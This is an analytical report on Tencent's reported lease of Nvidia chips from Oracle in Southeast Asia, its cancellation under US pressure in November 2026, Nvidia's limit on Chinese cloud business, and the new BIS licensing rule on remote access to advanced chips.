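The leased chips could have done roughly 140 times as many operations in three months as it took to train Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released openly in 2024. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Hunyuan-Large. The same method gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a smaller Chinese company's model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

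American companies had worked at the larger scale for some time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The leased chips could have matched GPT-4's training in about six days and Grok 4's in about five months. The lease would have brought Tencent within reach of the largest training runs of 2025, though the leading American developers have probably done larger ones since.

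These comparisons assume that all the chips train the same model. The chips were in several data centres, and a training run spread over distant sites loses time while the sites exchange results. If Oracle had divided the chips equally among four sites, Tencent could have done about 8 × 10²⁵ operations at one site in 90 days, still almost four times GPT-4's total. Tencent's researchers would also have needed chips for experiments, which can use a large part of a developer's computing power.

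The lease was moderate in size by American industry standards but very large for a Chinese company. Oracle has said its largest clusters will initially hold up to 800,000 Nvidia chips, eight times as many as the lease covered. If they were H100s, the leased chips would equal about a tenth of ChinaTalk's spring estimate for everything Chinese companies rented abroad. They would also outnumber the 75,000 H200s that US licences reportedly allowed each Chinese customer to buy.

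Electricity supply may be why Oracle needed more than one site. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts.

### Tencent's reasons

Tencent was late to the competition among Chinese AI developers and was spending heavily to catch up. According to RYT9, its latest Hunyuan models had improved greatly within a few months and seemed to be closing the gap with DeepSeek and Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) reports that the company had reorganised its data and computing units and was aggressively recruiting prominent researchers. Those researchers needed chips, and a long lease offered many at once.

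Tencent's executives had said the company would use new computing power first to train larger Hunyuan models and then to run them, and that Tencent Cloud could later rent out what was left over. These plans were for new capacity in general, and nobody at Tencent publicly tied them to Oracle.

WeChat could need an enormous amount of computing power to run models. Tencent was adding an agent called Xiaowei to the app, according to Patrizio. Users would tell it in ordinary language to order food or book a service, and it would do so through the millions of small apps, called "mini programs", that run inside WeChat. WeChat has about 1.4 billion users, and an agent may run a model many times to complete one errand.

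Chips in Southeast Asia were not well suited to that work, because Chinese rules restrict the transfer of private data abroad and most WeChat users are in China. Tencent could instead have trained models on the leased chips and kept its domestic chips for answering Chinese users. The leased chips would also have been useful for serving customers outside China. According to ChinaTechNews, Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, had told staff that games and cloud services were the company's main hope for growth abroad.

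Tencent's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026 was 53 billion yuan (about $8 billion), 176 per cent more than a year earlier. ChinaTechNews attributes the increase mainly to advance payments for computing power and data centres. Free cash flow was minus 13.8 billion yuan (about minus $2.06 billion). According to Dina, the Financial Times called it the first negative figure in more than a decade. John Lo, the chief financial officer, attributed this to spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing.

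The shortfall nearly equals the reported advance to Oracle of about $2.1 billion. If Tencent paid all of the advance in the second quarter, its free cash flow would have been about zero without it. The match may be a coincidence, since free cash flow reflects many payments and Lo did not mention Oracle. Even the whole advance would explain only about two-fifths of the roughly 34 billion yuan rise in Tencent's capital expenditure, so Tencent was also paying others.

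Tencent could afford the lease. At an average of $1.4 billion a year, it would have cost less than 5% of Tencent's annual capital spending at the second-quarter rate. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, defended the company's overall capital spending, saying there was "clear downside protection" as well as substantial upside. He may have meant that Tencent could rent out unused capacity, an option that was worth more while chips were scarce. It is not known whether Oracle's contract allowed Tencent to sublet.

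Domestic chips gave Tencent a partial alternative. It is an investor in Enflame, a Chinese AI chipmaker whose shares nearly tripled on their first day of trading in Shanghai in September 2026. But Tencent had long been looking beyond China. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that Tencent and Alibaba had both held talks with Nvidia while ByteDance was already renting from Oracle.

### Oracle's reasons

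Oracle had promised its customers far more computing power than it could pay for from its earnings. Its largest commitment was to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which had contracted for 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. According to DIGITIMES, OpenAI was to pay an average of $60 billion a year from 2027, although its revenue in mid-2025 was running at only about $10 billion a year. DIGITIMES warned that Oracle would depend on one client for much of its future revenue and might have to borrow to buy the chips. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025.

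Dina reported that by October 2026 Oracle's free cash flow had been negative for several quarters and the company was spending more on data centres than it earned in revenue. Investors had become wary of Oracle, and its shares had fallen 29.5 per cent since the start of the year.

Tencent was a profitable company that would pay $2.1 billion before receiving most of the service. Patrizio noted that the advance would give Oracle substantial funds for building the infrastructure. At the price Oracle had agreed for its OpenAI order, the advance would buy about 21,000 GB200 units, only about a twentieth of that order.

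The lease would also have done little to reduce Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. Tencent's $1.4 billion a year was about 2 per cent of what OpenAI was due to pay. If the chips were older ones, however, Oracle had another reason to want the contract, because a five-year lease would have shifted to Tencent much of the risk that faster chips would leave little demand for H100s in 2030.

Oracle had already worked for ByteDance, a similar customer, and US rules did not generally require a licence for such leases. The risk was political, because Oracle was committing itself until about 2031 to a business that Congress and two administrations had already tried to restrict. It was also taking a large payment that it might have to return.

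### The reaction in October

According to Dina, Investor's Business Daily reported that Oracle's shares barely moved on 1 October. An additional $1.4 billion a year was small compared with Oracle's other contracts.

The news spread quickly without new evidence. Holloway (2026), in *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease*, stressed on the first day that neither company had confirmed the lease, but judged that it fitted the numbers. Other outlets were less careful. ChinaTechNews, for example, wrote that Tencent "has executed" the agreement and would use the chips for its core research, with no sign that it had its own sources. The repeated figures of $7 billion and 100,000 chips all come from the Financial Times.

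Commentators disagreed more about what the lease meant than about whether it was lawful. The Financial Times had written that US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in this way. ChinaTechNews called the lease a "vital technological bridge" between Chinese AI and American chips, and thought it showed how closely the two countries' industries remained linked. Patrizio saw a growing problem for US policy, because renting abroad made access to AI chips harder to control. Officials in Washington evidently shared his concern. On 4 November, Stan relayed a second Financial Times report that Oracle had cancelled the lease under pressure from the Trump administration.

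## How the lease was cancelled in November 2026

### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times published its second report on Wednesday 4 November, five weeks after it first described the lease. It again cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that US officials had approached Oracle with concerns about the lease and that Oracle had cancelled it. Reuters summarised this as "bowing to pressure from the Trump administration", in a report that Business Standard carried as *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026).

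Reuters and the other outlets that relayed the report did not name the officials or their department, say when they approached the company, or explain their concerns. The Commerce Department seems the most likely, because its export control agency, BIS, was about to issue its own rule on rented chips. But the officials could also have come from the White House or the Defense Department, which had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025 (Tencent called the listing a mistake). They may have worried about military use or about the size of the lease.

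It is also unclear whether the officials acted before or after the lease became public. If they learned of it from the newspaper on 1 October, Oracle gave up the contract, which was to run for five years, within five weeks of their finding out. If they had known since Tencent signed, they may have been pressing Oracle privately for months.

Only EconoTimes says how many sources the American part of the story had. It cites two people familiar with the plan but does not appear to have spoken to them, so the number probably comes from the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and the other outlets repeated either the Financial Times or Reuters. The many headlines of 4 and 5 November therefore come from a single piece of reporting. The rule that followed twelve days later makes it more plausible that officials objected to such leases, but it does not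 show that they contacted Oracle.

Oracle may have needed little persuading to cancel, because the market price for renting chips was higher than what Tencent was paying. Tencent paid about $1.60 per chip per hour by the earlier calculation, while completed H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 in mid-October. If the chips were H100s and Oracle could rent them all out again at that price, it would collect about $5 billion more over five years. That is an upper limit, because renting out 100,000 chips at once would require a discount and prices could fall.

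On the other hand, Oracle needed cash. Stan reports that it had recently priced a $20 billion funding round with interest of up to 8.65 per cent. At that rate, borrowing the $2.1 billion that Tencent was to pay in advance would cost about $180 million a year. No one has reported that Oracle wanted to leave the lease for commercial reasons. Still, the cancellation alone is poor evidence of how much pressure the officials applied.

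### Conflicts between the accounts

The accounts disagree about whether there was a contract to cancel. Reuters reports that Tencent had signed one. Business Standard, which ran the Reuters text, calls the deal "proposed" in the line under its headline. EconoTimes and IANS's *Oracle cancels Tencent AI Chip leasing deal following US pressure* (2026) also call it "proposed", though IANS calls it an agreement as well.

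Editors probably introduced the word "proposed" when they rewrote the story. The $2 billion advance also suggests that the contract was signed, since companies rarely pay that much on a proposal.

The sources also disagree about when the lease was signed. ServerNews' *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026), a Russian summary of a Data Center Dynamics article, says the deal ended only a few weeks after it was signed. The October reports said Tencent had signed earlier in the year and linked the rent to its second-quarter cash flow. ServerNews or its source was probably counting from the day the lease became public.

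EconoTimes also wrote that the arrangement "excluded use in China", which looks like a misreading. Reuters reported instead that the chips were not available in China because of restrictions by both governments. If the lease had excluded use in China, Tencent's engineers could not have used the chips remotely from Shenzhen, and it would have been far less useful to them.

### The visit from Guangdong

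Tencent is headquartered in Shenzhen, in the southern province of Guangdong. According to the Financial Times, top provincial officials visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. EconoTimes attributes this to one person. It is not known when the officials visited or whether they mentioned Oracle. IANS wrote that they urged Tencent to use domestic chips instead of relying on foreign technology, a stronger demand than the one Reuters reported.

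The visitors were provincial officials. Stan described their visit as pressure from Beijing, but none of the accounts says that the central government sent them.

Their request did match national policy. Liu (2025), in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*, reported that in the two weeks before 12 August 2025 the internet regulator had ordered companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. By that September, several companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000D chips. The regulator told companies that month to stop testing and ordering them, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report based on three people. Bloomberg corrected its first version because the Financial Times had withdrawn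 a claim that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips.

In both cases a national regulator told companies to stop buying particular goods. The Guangdong officials reportedly made a request, which Tencent could have met by ordering more chips from Huawei or Enflame while keeping its lease abroad.

The American part in the cancellation is therefore better established than the Chinese one. Oracle ended the lease, and the people who described the cancellation said that US officials had approached Oracle. The visit to Tencent may well have taken place, but nobody has reported that it led Tencent to give up the chips, and EconoTimes calls the two governments' actions "separate interventions". It is speculation, but the visit might help explain why Tencent didn't protest publicly, since Tencent would gain little by complaining about losing American chips when its own government wants it to buy Chinese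 ones.

### How Washington could stop a lease without a rule

IANS noted that such leases were still allowed on 4 November, but that US companies faced growing pressure to limit their business with Chinese customers. Officials had both formal and informal ways to stop a lease.

BIS can write to a company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or destination. The requirement binds that company as soon as the letter arrives, and BIS need not publish anything. Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022 about sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, and the public learned of it when Nvidia told its investors five days later. BIS issued its general rule about six weeks after the letter. In April 2025, BIS also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip by letter.

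To block Oracle's lease, BIS would have had to get around its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is a service. It could have required a licence for shipping more chips to the data centres in Southeast Asia. This would have stopped the lease if Oracle still had to install the hardware, but would have done little if the chips were already running. BIS could also have used its powers over "U.S. persons", which do cover services, but only if it connected Tencent's use of the chips to weapons programmes or military intelligence.

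A conversation with officials can change a company's legal position. The May 2025 guidance depended on whether a supplier had "knowledge" of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, and the EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. If officials had told Oracle that Chinese military intelligence was likely to use Tencent's models, Oracle could hardly have continued as if it did not know. But the accounts do not say that officials told Oracle anything like this.

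Another method is to attach conditions to chip licences. The United States set conditions on how ByteDance could use the H200s it wanted to buy, and BIS could similarly license chips for a foreign data centre only if the operator kept out Chinese tenants. Oracle generally needed no licence for chips in Southeast Asia, so BIS could not directly impose such a condition on this lease.

Oracle did need licences for business elsewhere. In May 2025 it joined a project to run a large cluster with OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, where advanced chips require them. Officials could have hinted that approvals there would come more easily without the Tencent lease, though there is no evidence that they did.

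Informal persuasion needs no legal power, and it is the only one of these methods that the reports connect with Oracle. Officials raised concerns and Oracle acted. No account mentions a letter or a licence condition. A formal step remains possible, because Oracle might not have disclosed a letter when the lease, at $1.4 billion a year, was small beside its other contracts.

Oracle had reason to heed a government request because it is one of four companies that share a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Officials may also have told Oracle that a licensing rule was coming. BIS was almost certainly working on the rule when Oracle cancelled, since an agency can rarely draft such a rule and clear it with other departments in twelve days. If Oracle expected a licence requirement, it would have had little reason to defend a lease running until 2031.

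A supplier can usually be excused from a contract if a government order forbids it to perform, but no order to Oracle was published. As far as anyone has reported, Oracle had only the officials' concerns. Its right to withdraw would then have depended on the contract, for instance on a clause about regulatory risk, and neither company has published the terms. It is also unclear how much of the advance Tencent had paid, and whether Oracle returned it or owed compensation.

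Other cloud companies could not tell whether officials had objected to Tencent, to the number of chips, or to the publicity. ByteDance was already renting a large cluster from Oracle in Johor, and it is unclear from accounts of the cancellation whether officials objected to that as well. Under a rule, officials would have had to treat the two customers alike or explain why they did not.

Oracle probably gave up little chance of going to court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. But if the government had formally required a licence, Oracle could have applied for one and received a decision. An informal approach benefited the government because officials could stop one lease without committing to a general policy, and could later drop their objection without repealing anything.

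### The first responses

Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond when Reuters asked about the report on 4 November, and TechNode's article the next day included no reply either. A listed company has some reason to correct a false report that it has lost $7 billion of business, so the lack of a denial slightly supports the Financial Times report. This evidence is weak because Oracle had also declined to confirm the lease in October, when the news was good for it.

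The early coverage contains no Chinese government response to the Oracle report either. A day earlier, the foreign ministry had answered a question about a related report that Nvidia was limiting how much its cloud customers could rent to Chinese companies. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of that report. Without threatening retaliation, she added that Beijing wanted businesses of every nationality to receive "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" treatment.

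### Nvidia's 49 per cent limit

The Nvidia report had also come from the Financial Times, which cited five people familiar with the matter. Nvidia was requiring cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to Stan. The requirement applied only to new contracts. Nvidia had not imposed such a limit before.

Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed on the instruction to limit Chinese business only by word of mouth. They had been doing so "in recent months" and also checked whether customers complied, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* that cloud companies would now have to track how much of their business was Chinese. The limit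 applied to Nvidia's customers worldwide, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026).

It is less clear what the 49 per cent measured. Stan's articles refer to a share of services, of capacity and, later, of GPUs. A share of revenue can differ from a share of chips, because customers pay different prices. If Nvidia measured the share across the whole company rather than at each data centre, an operator with enough American customers could rent an entire Malaysian site to a Chinese tenant.

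However Nvidia measured the limit, small operators had the most to lose. Tencent had taken most of the first 15,000 chips at the Japanese company Datasection. If the limit applied to chips, a new operator of that size could rent no more than 7,350 to Chinese companies. To rent 15,000 to them, it would need about 30,600 chips in total and non-Chinese customers for the rest. The British company Nscale, which earned 73 per cent of its 2025 sales from ByteDance, would have far exceeded a limit based on revenue.

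According to ServerNews, a company in Singapore said the limit would "certainly" damage business if Nvidia enforced it strictly, because most potential customers there had some connection with China. The comment suggests that operators did not yet know how strict Nvidia would be.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit when the news agency AFP asked about it. "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide," it said in a statement. It argued that US policy encourages cloud companies everywhere to build on American technology. Nvidia was arguing for selling widely, which does not explain why it would turn customers away.

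The most likely explanation is that Nvidia wanted to reduce its exposure to smuggling and political criticism. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors had charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. Nvidia had responded to smuggling more broadly by creating a "white list" of organisations that had passed its checks. ServerNews reports that the list cut the number of Nvidia's Asian customers by more than half and reduced smuggling. A cloud company with real customers outside China is also less likely to be a front for sending chips there.

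The white list seems to have increased demand for rented chips. With fewer smuggled chips available, Chinese technology companies looked for more capacity at foreign cloud companies, according to ServerNews. Chips were so scarce inside China that one set of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for 18.5 million yuan (about $2.8 million), against an official price of about $600,000 elsewhere. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, concluded that supply was running short through both of China's routes to Nvidia computing power, renting abroad and buying the weaker cards that US rules allowed.

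Nvidia may also have hoped that a moderate limit of its own, which at 49 per cent still left a large market, would keep Washington from imposing a stricter one. None of the five people is reported to have said that US officials asked for the limit, and no US rule at the time set that figure. Stan saw the limit and Oracle's cancellation as signs of closer American scrutiny. The timing supports this view, although Nvidia had apparently started giving the instruction well before the first week of November.

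The officials who approached Oracle were objecting to a lease that Nvidia's limit allowed. The limit did not apply to existing contracts, and Tencent had signed months earlier. Even a new contract would probably have been allowed if Nvidia counted chips across the whole company. Oracle had agreed to buy about 800,000 Blackwell chips for its OpenAI work alone. With another 100,000 for Tencent and 250,000 for ByteDance, the largest size that analysts had projected for its cluster, the Chinese share would be about 30 per cent. Nvidia's method left large American cloud companies free to serve Chinese customers and mainly restricted small Asian ones.

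Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a cloud company that ignored the limit, but it had no obvious way to make that company break a lease it had already signed. Within weeks, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further and refused to supply cloud companies that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By then the Commerce Department's licensing rule had taken effect.

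## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. Suppliers of advanced AI chips now need a licence to equip a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. BIS issued this as an interim final rule, so it applied before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

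### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The Commerce Department had been working on the rule since at least August. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule* (2026) relayed a report by The Information from late that month about planned controls on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Tencent's lease became public on 1 October.

In the second week of November, a scandal over the Singapore company Megaspeed International put the department under pressure to act. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would break the older export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the businesswoman Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion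 in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive that week after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

The affair also divided the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension on the day of the rule and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

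That evening the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By their account, the government was active well before the scandal, but it was Nvidia that stopped the sales.

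BIS did not mention Oracle or Tencent when it announced the rule, and the press connected it with the Nvidia scandal instead. Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), wrote that the rule followed increased scrutiny after the scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. Neither the scandal nor the reports about Oracle can have prompted work on the rule, since The Information had already described that work in August. The scandal probably affected the release date. A few days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

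If the rule and the Oracle case are linked, the planned rule more likely influenced the case than the other way round. Officials already preparing a licence requirement had an obvious reason to object to a five-year lease that would be one of the largest arrangements the requirement covered.

### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

The announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

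The statement seems to conflict with The Information's reports that the Commerce Department was drafting and then finalising the rule. Both could be true if the Treasury and the National Security Council took over a draft that Commerce had begun. No official has explained who wrote which parts.

BIS may have wanted to avoid responsibility for the text. Trump left for Asia on the day of the rule, expecting to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping there, and Lutnick had just been criticised for moving too slowly. Naming the Treasury made it clear whose policy this was if Beijing or American companies complained. BIS still has to interpret the rule, decide on licences and punish violations, even though it says other officials wrote the text.

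### Section 744.24

The main part of the rule is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a licence for anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips with "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or another D:5 country. This is an end-use control, so section 744.24 does not apply to the same chips if the data centre's only tenants are Korean banks. BIS did not license the rental itself because in 2009 it had classed renting out computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it direct power over remote access, had not passed the Senate.

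The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that BIS had narrowed its old position on cloud computing. Renting out a chip is still not an export, but a cloud company that plans to rent on a large scale to Chinese customers may no longer be able to get the chips.

Section 744.24 applies when the customer has its headquarters in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the data centre is. It therefore applies to Nscale's site in Norway as well as Oracle's in Malaysia. Johnson incorrectly described the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

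The test is what the supplier knows or thinks highly probable at the time of the transaction. BIS also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A server maker that never asks a cloud company about its tenants therefore takes a considerable risk.

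The rule classifies a customer by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, the same test BIS has used for chip sales since 2023. Morrison Foerster notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the rule treats Macau like a D:5 country. Spring, the Singapore subsidiary through which ByteDance reportedly rented from Nscale, would count as Chinese. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power "to or for" a Chinese company, so a cloud company could not avoid it by renting to a Thai reseller that it knew would pass the capacity on to Tencent. The word "for" probably also covers a contractor that trains a model on Tencent's behalf.

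The section covers AI chips (entry 3A090), computers containing them (entry 4A090), and related software and technology. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, when a supplier ships it separately. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. According to Morrison Foerster, Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so a controlled American chip stays under the rule even after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

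BIS explained the control in military and intelligence terms. It wrote that large amounts of computing power could help train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. Its 2025 guidance had reached training only where the supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. A supplier now needs a licence even if Tencent wants the chips for a shopping assistant, and even if it wants only to run finished models. (The text has "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever earlier rules had "AI". BIS adopted the term under an executive order, and it does not change which chips the rule covers.)

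BIS exempted one civilian use, "commercial recommender systems", reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social network shows next. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, which gives Chinese companies a better chance of renting chips than of buying them. BIS would presume denial if Tencent applied to buy Nvidia's B200 chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but if an American cloud company applied to install the same chips for Tencent to rent, BIS would in principle consider the application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had introduced the same standard in January for sales of weaker chips to China.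 BIS attached demanding conditions to those sales, so approval for rentals may still be hard to get.

### Twelve million TPP

The licence requirement applies only to "significant" computing power, which BIS defined as more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the individual chips. With a TPP of about 15,800 for the H100 and 36,000 for the B200, the limit comes to

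12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s, or

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

The B200s would fit into five of the 32 racks that Indosat bought for INF Tech. They would draw about 0.7 megawatts with their cooling, and 758 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts. In its 2025 guidance, BIS had recommended extra scrutiny only for data centres of ten megawatts or more.

Every large rental for which a chip count is public exceeds the limit:

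| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech from Indosat | 2,304 Blackwell | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance from Aolani, as planned | 36,000 B200 | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent from Oracle, if H100s | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 132 |
| Tencent from Oracle, if B200s | 100,000 | 3.6 billion | 300 |

A cluster of 758 H100s, just under the limit, would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, slightly more than Tencent needed to train Hunyuan-Large. It would need more than fifty years to match the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. Renting it would cost about $18 million a year at the mid-October market price of $2.74 per chip per hour. The limit therefore still allows university groups, start-ups and ordinary business customers to rent chips, and large developers to run experiments, but it is too low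 for training a leading model of 2025 or 2026.

TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect the calculation. A customer could rent 700 H100s for five years without crossing the threshold, but would cross it by renting 1,000 for even a week.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a cloud company rented 500 H100s to Tencent at each of four sites, each site would provide about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites were linked, the total would be about 32 million TPP and the company's suppliers would need a licence.

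### Data centres that already have chips

BIS applied section 744.24 to later changes of use as well as shipments, because a cloud company could otherwise install chips for European customers and rent them to ByteDance a month later. If a data centre starts to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence, even though the chips do not move. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

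Legally, BIS treats the new tenant's arrival as an in-country transfer, because the end use of the chips changes.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This penalty would hurt a company like Oracle, which needs a constant supply of new Nvidia chips, but it would matter less to a small operator with one building, one Chinese tenant and no plans to expand.

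Johnson wrote that companies with pending chip sales also had 90 days. Morrison Foerster reads the rule more strictly. It says shipments already on their way get 30 days, on certain conditions, and the 90 days are for data centres already in operation.

### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which advanced AI chips need a licence. It wrote that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips and regardless of the 12 million TPP threshold, so even a Malaysian cloud company that serves only Malaysian hospitals needs a licence for its chips.

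Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. Stan says the reports are monthly. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24. An American cloud company can import B200s into Malaysia for its American and European customers without a licence, but it needs a licence if it will rent more than 333 of them to Tencent.

This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage. Aolani would need two licences for its planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, one because of the country and one because of the customer, although a single application may cover both. If Aolani replaced ByteDance with Western tenants, it would still need the country licence. Datasection's site near Osaka is outside the five countries, so whether it needs a licence depends only on the customer.

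The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It said their countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls, and that it could ban individual foreign companies. These powers let the US respond if developers build their next data centres outside the five listed countries, for example in the Philippines or Vietnam. Some other destinations already needed licences under older requirements, which BIS restored when it removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

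The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries and packaging companies to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is too weak to need a licence.

### How the rule would have applied to Oracle's lease

Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease before BIS released the rule, so BIS never had to decide whether to allow it. If the lease had survived, section 744.24 would almost certainly have covered it, because Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen and 100,000 H100s have a total TPP about 132 times the threshold. The same number of Nvidia's older A100s, with a TPP of about 5,000 each, would still have had about 42 times the threshold.

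The part of section 744.24 that applied would have depended on how many chips Oracle had installed, which neither company has disclosed. Suppliers would have needed licences to ship any chips that had yet to arrive. Oracle knew who its customer was, and after the newspaper reports of October its suppliers could hardly have claimed not to know. Oracle would have needed a licence before handing over to Tencent any chips that were already in Southeast Asia but serving other customers. For any chips there that Tencent was already using, Oracle would have had until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

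The requirement for the five countries would not have stopped the lease. Oracle is an American company, so its suppliers could have sent chips to its data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence under that requirement and reported the shipments. The two parts of the rule address different problems. The country requirement guards mainly against chips disappearing from the data centres of little-known foreign companies, and nobody suggested that Oracle's would.

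The recommender exemption would have helped only if Tencent had used the chips to rank videos or advertisements, but its executives had said that new computing power would go first to training larger Hunyuan models. Dividing the chips among Oracle's data centres would not have helped either, because Oracle would have needed more than 130 sites with no links between them to stay under the threshold at each one.

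Oracle could have applied for a licence and received a formal decision, but approval seems unlikely because officials had reportedly already objected to the lease.

### Whether BIS had the power to do this

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step" towards keeping chips out of the wrong hands (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act ten months earlier, partly because many saw a gap in the agency's authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

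Opponents can use that history to argue that the rule exceeds BIS's authority, because Congress would have had little reason to pass a new law if BIS could already restrict rented chips. BIS has a good answer for new shipments. It has long made exports conditional on how the buyer will use the goods, as in its 2022 ban on supplying Chinese supercomputers, and a shipment of chips to Malaysia is plainly an export or a reexport.

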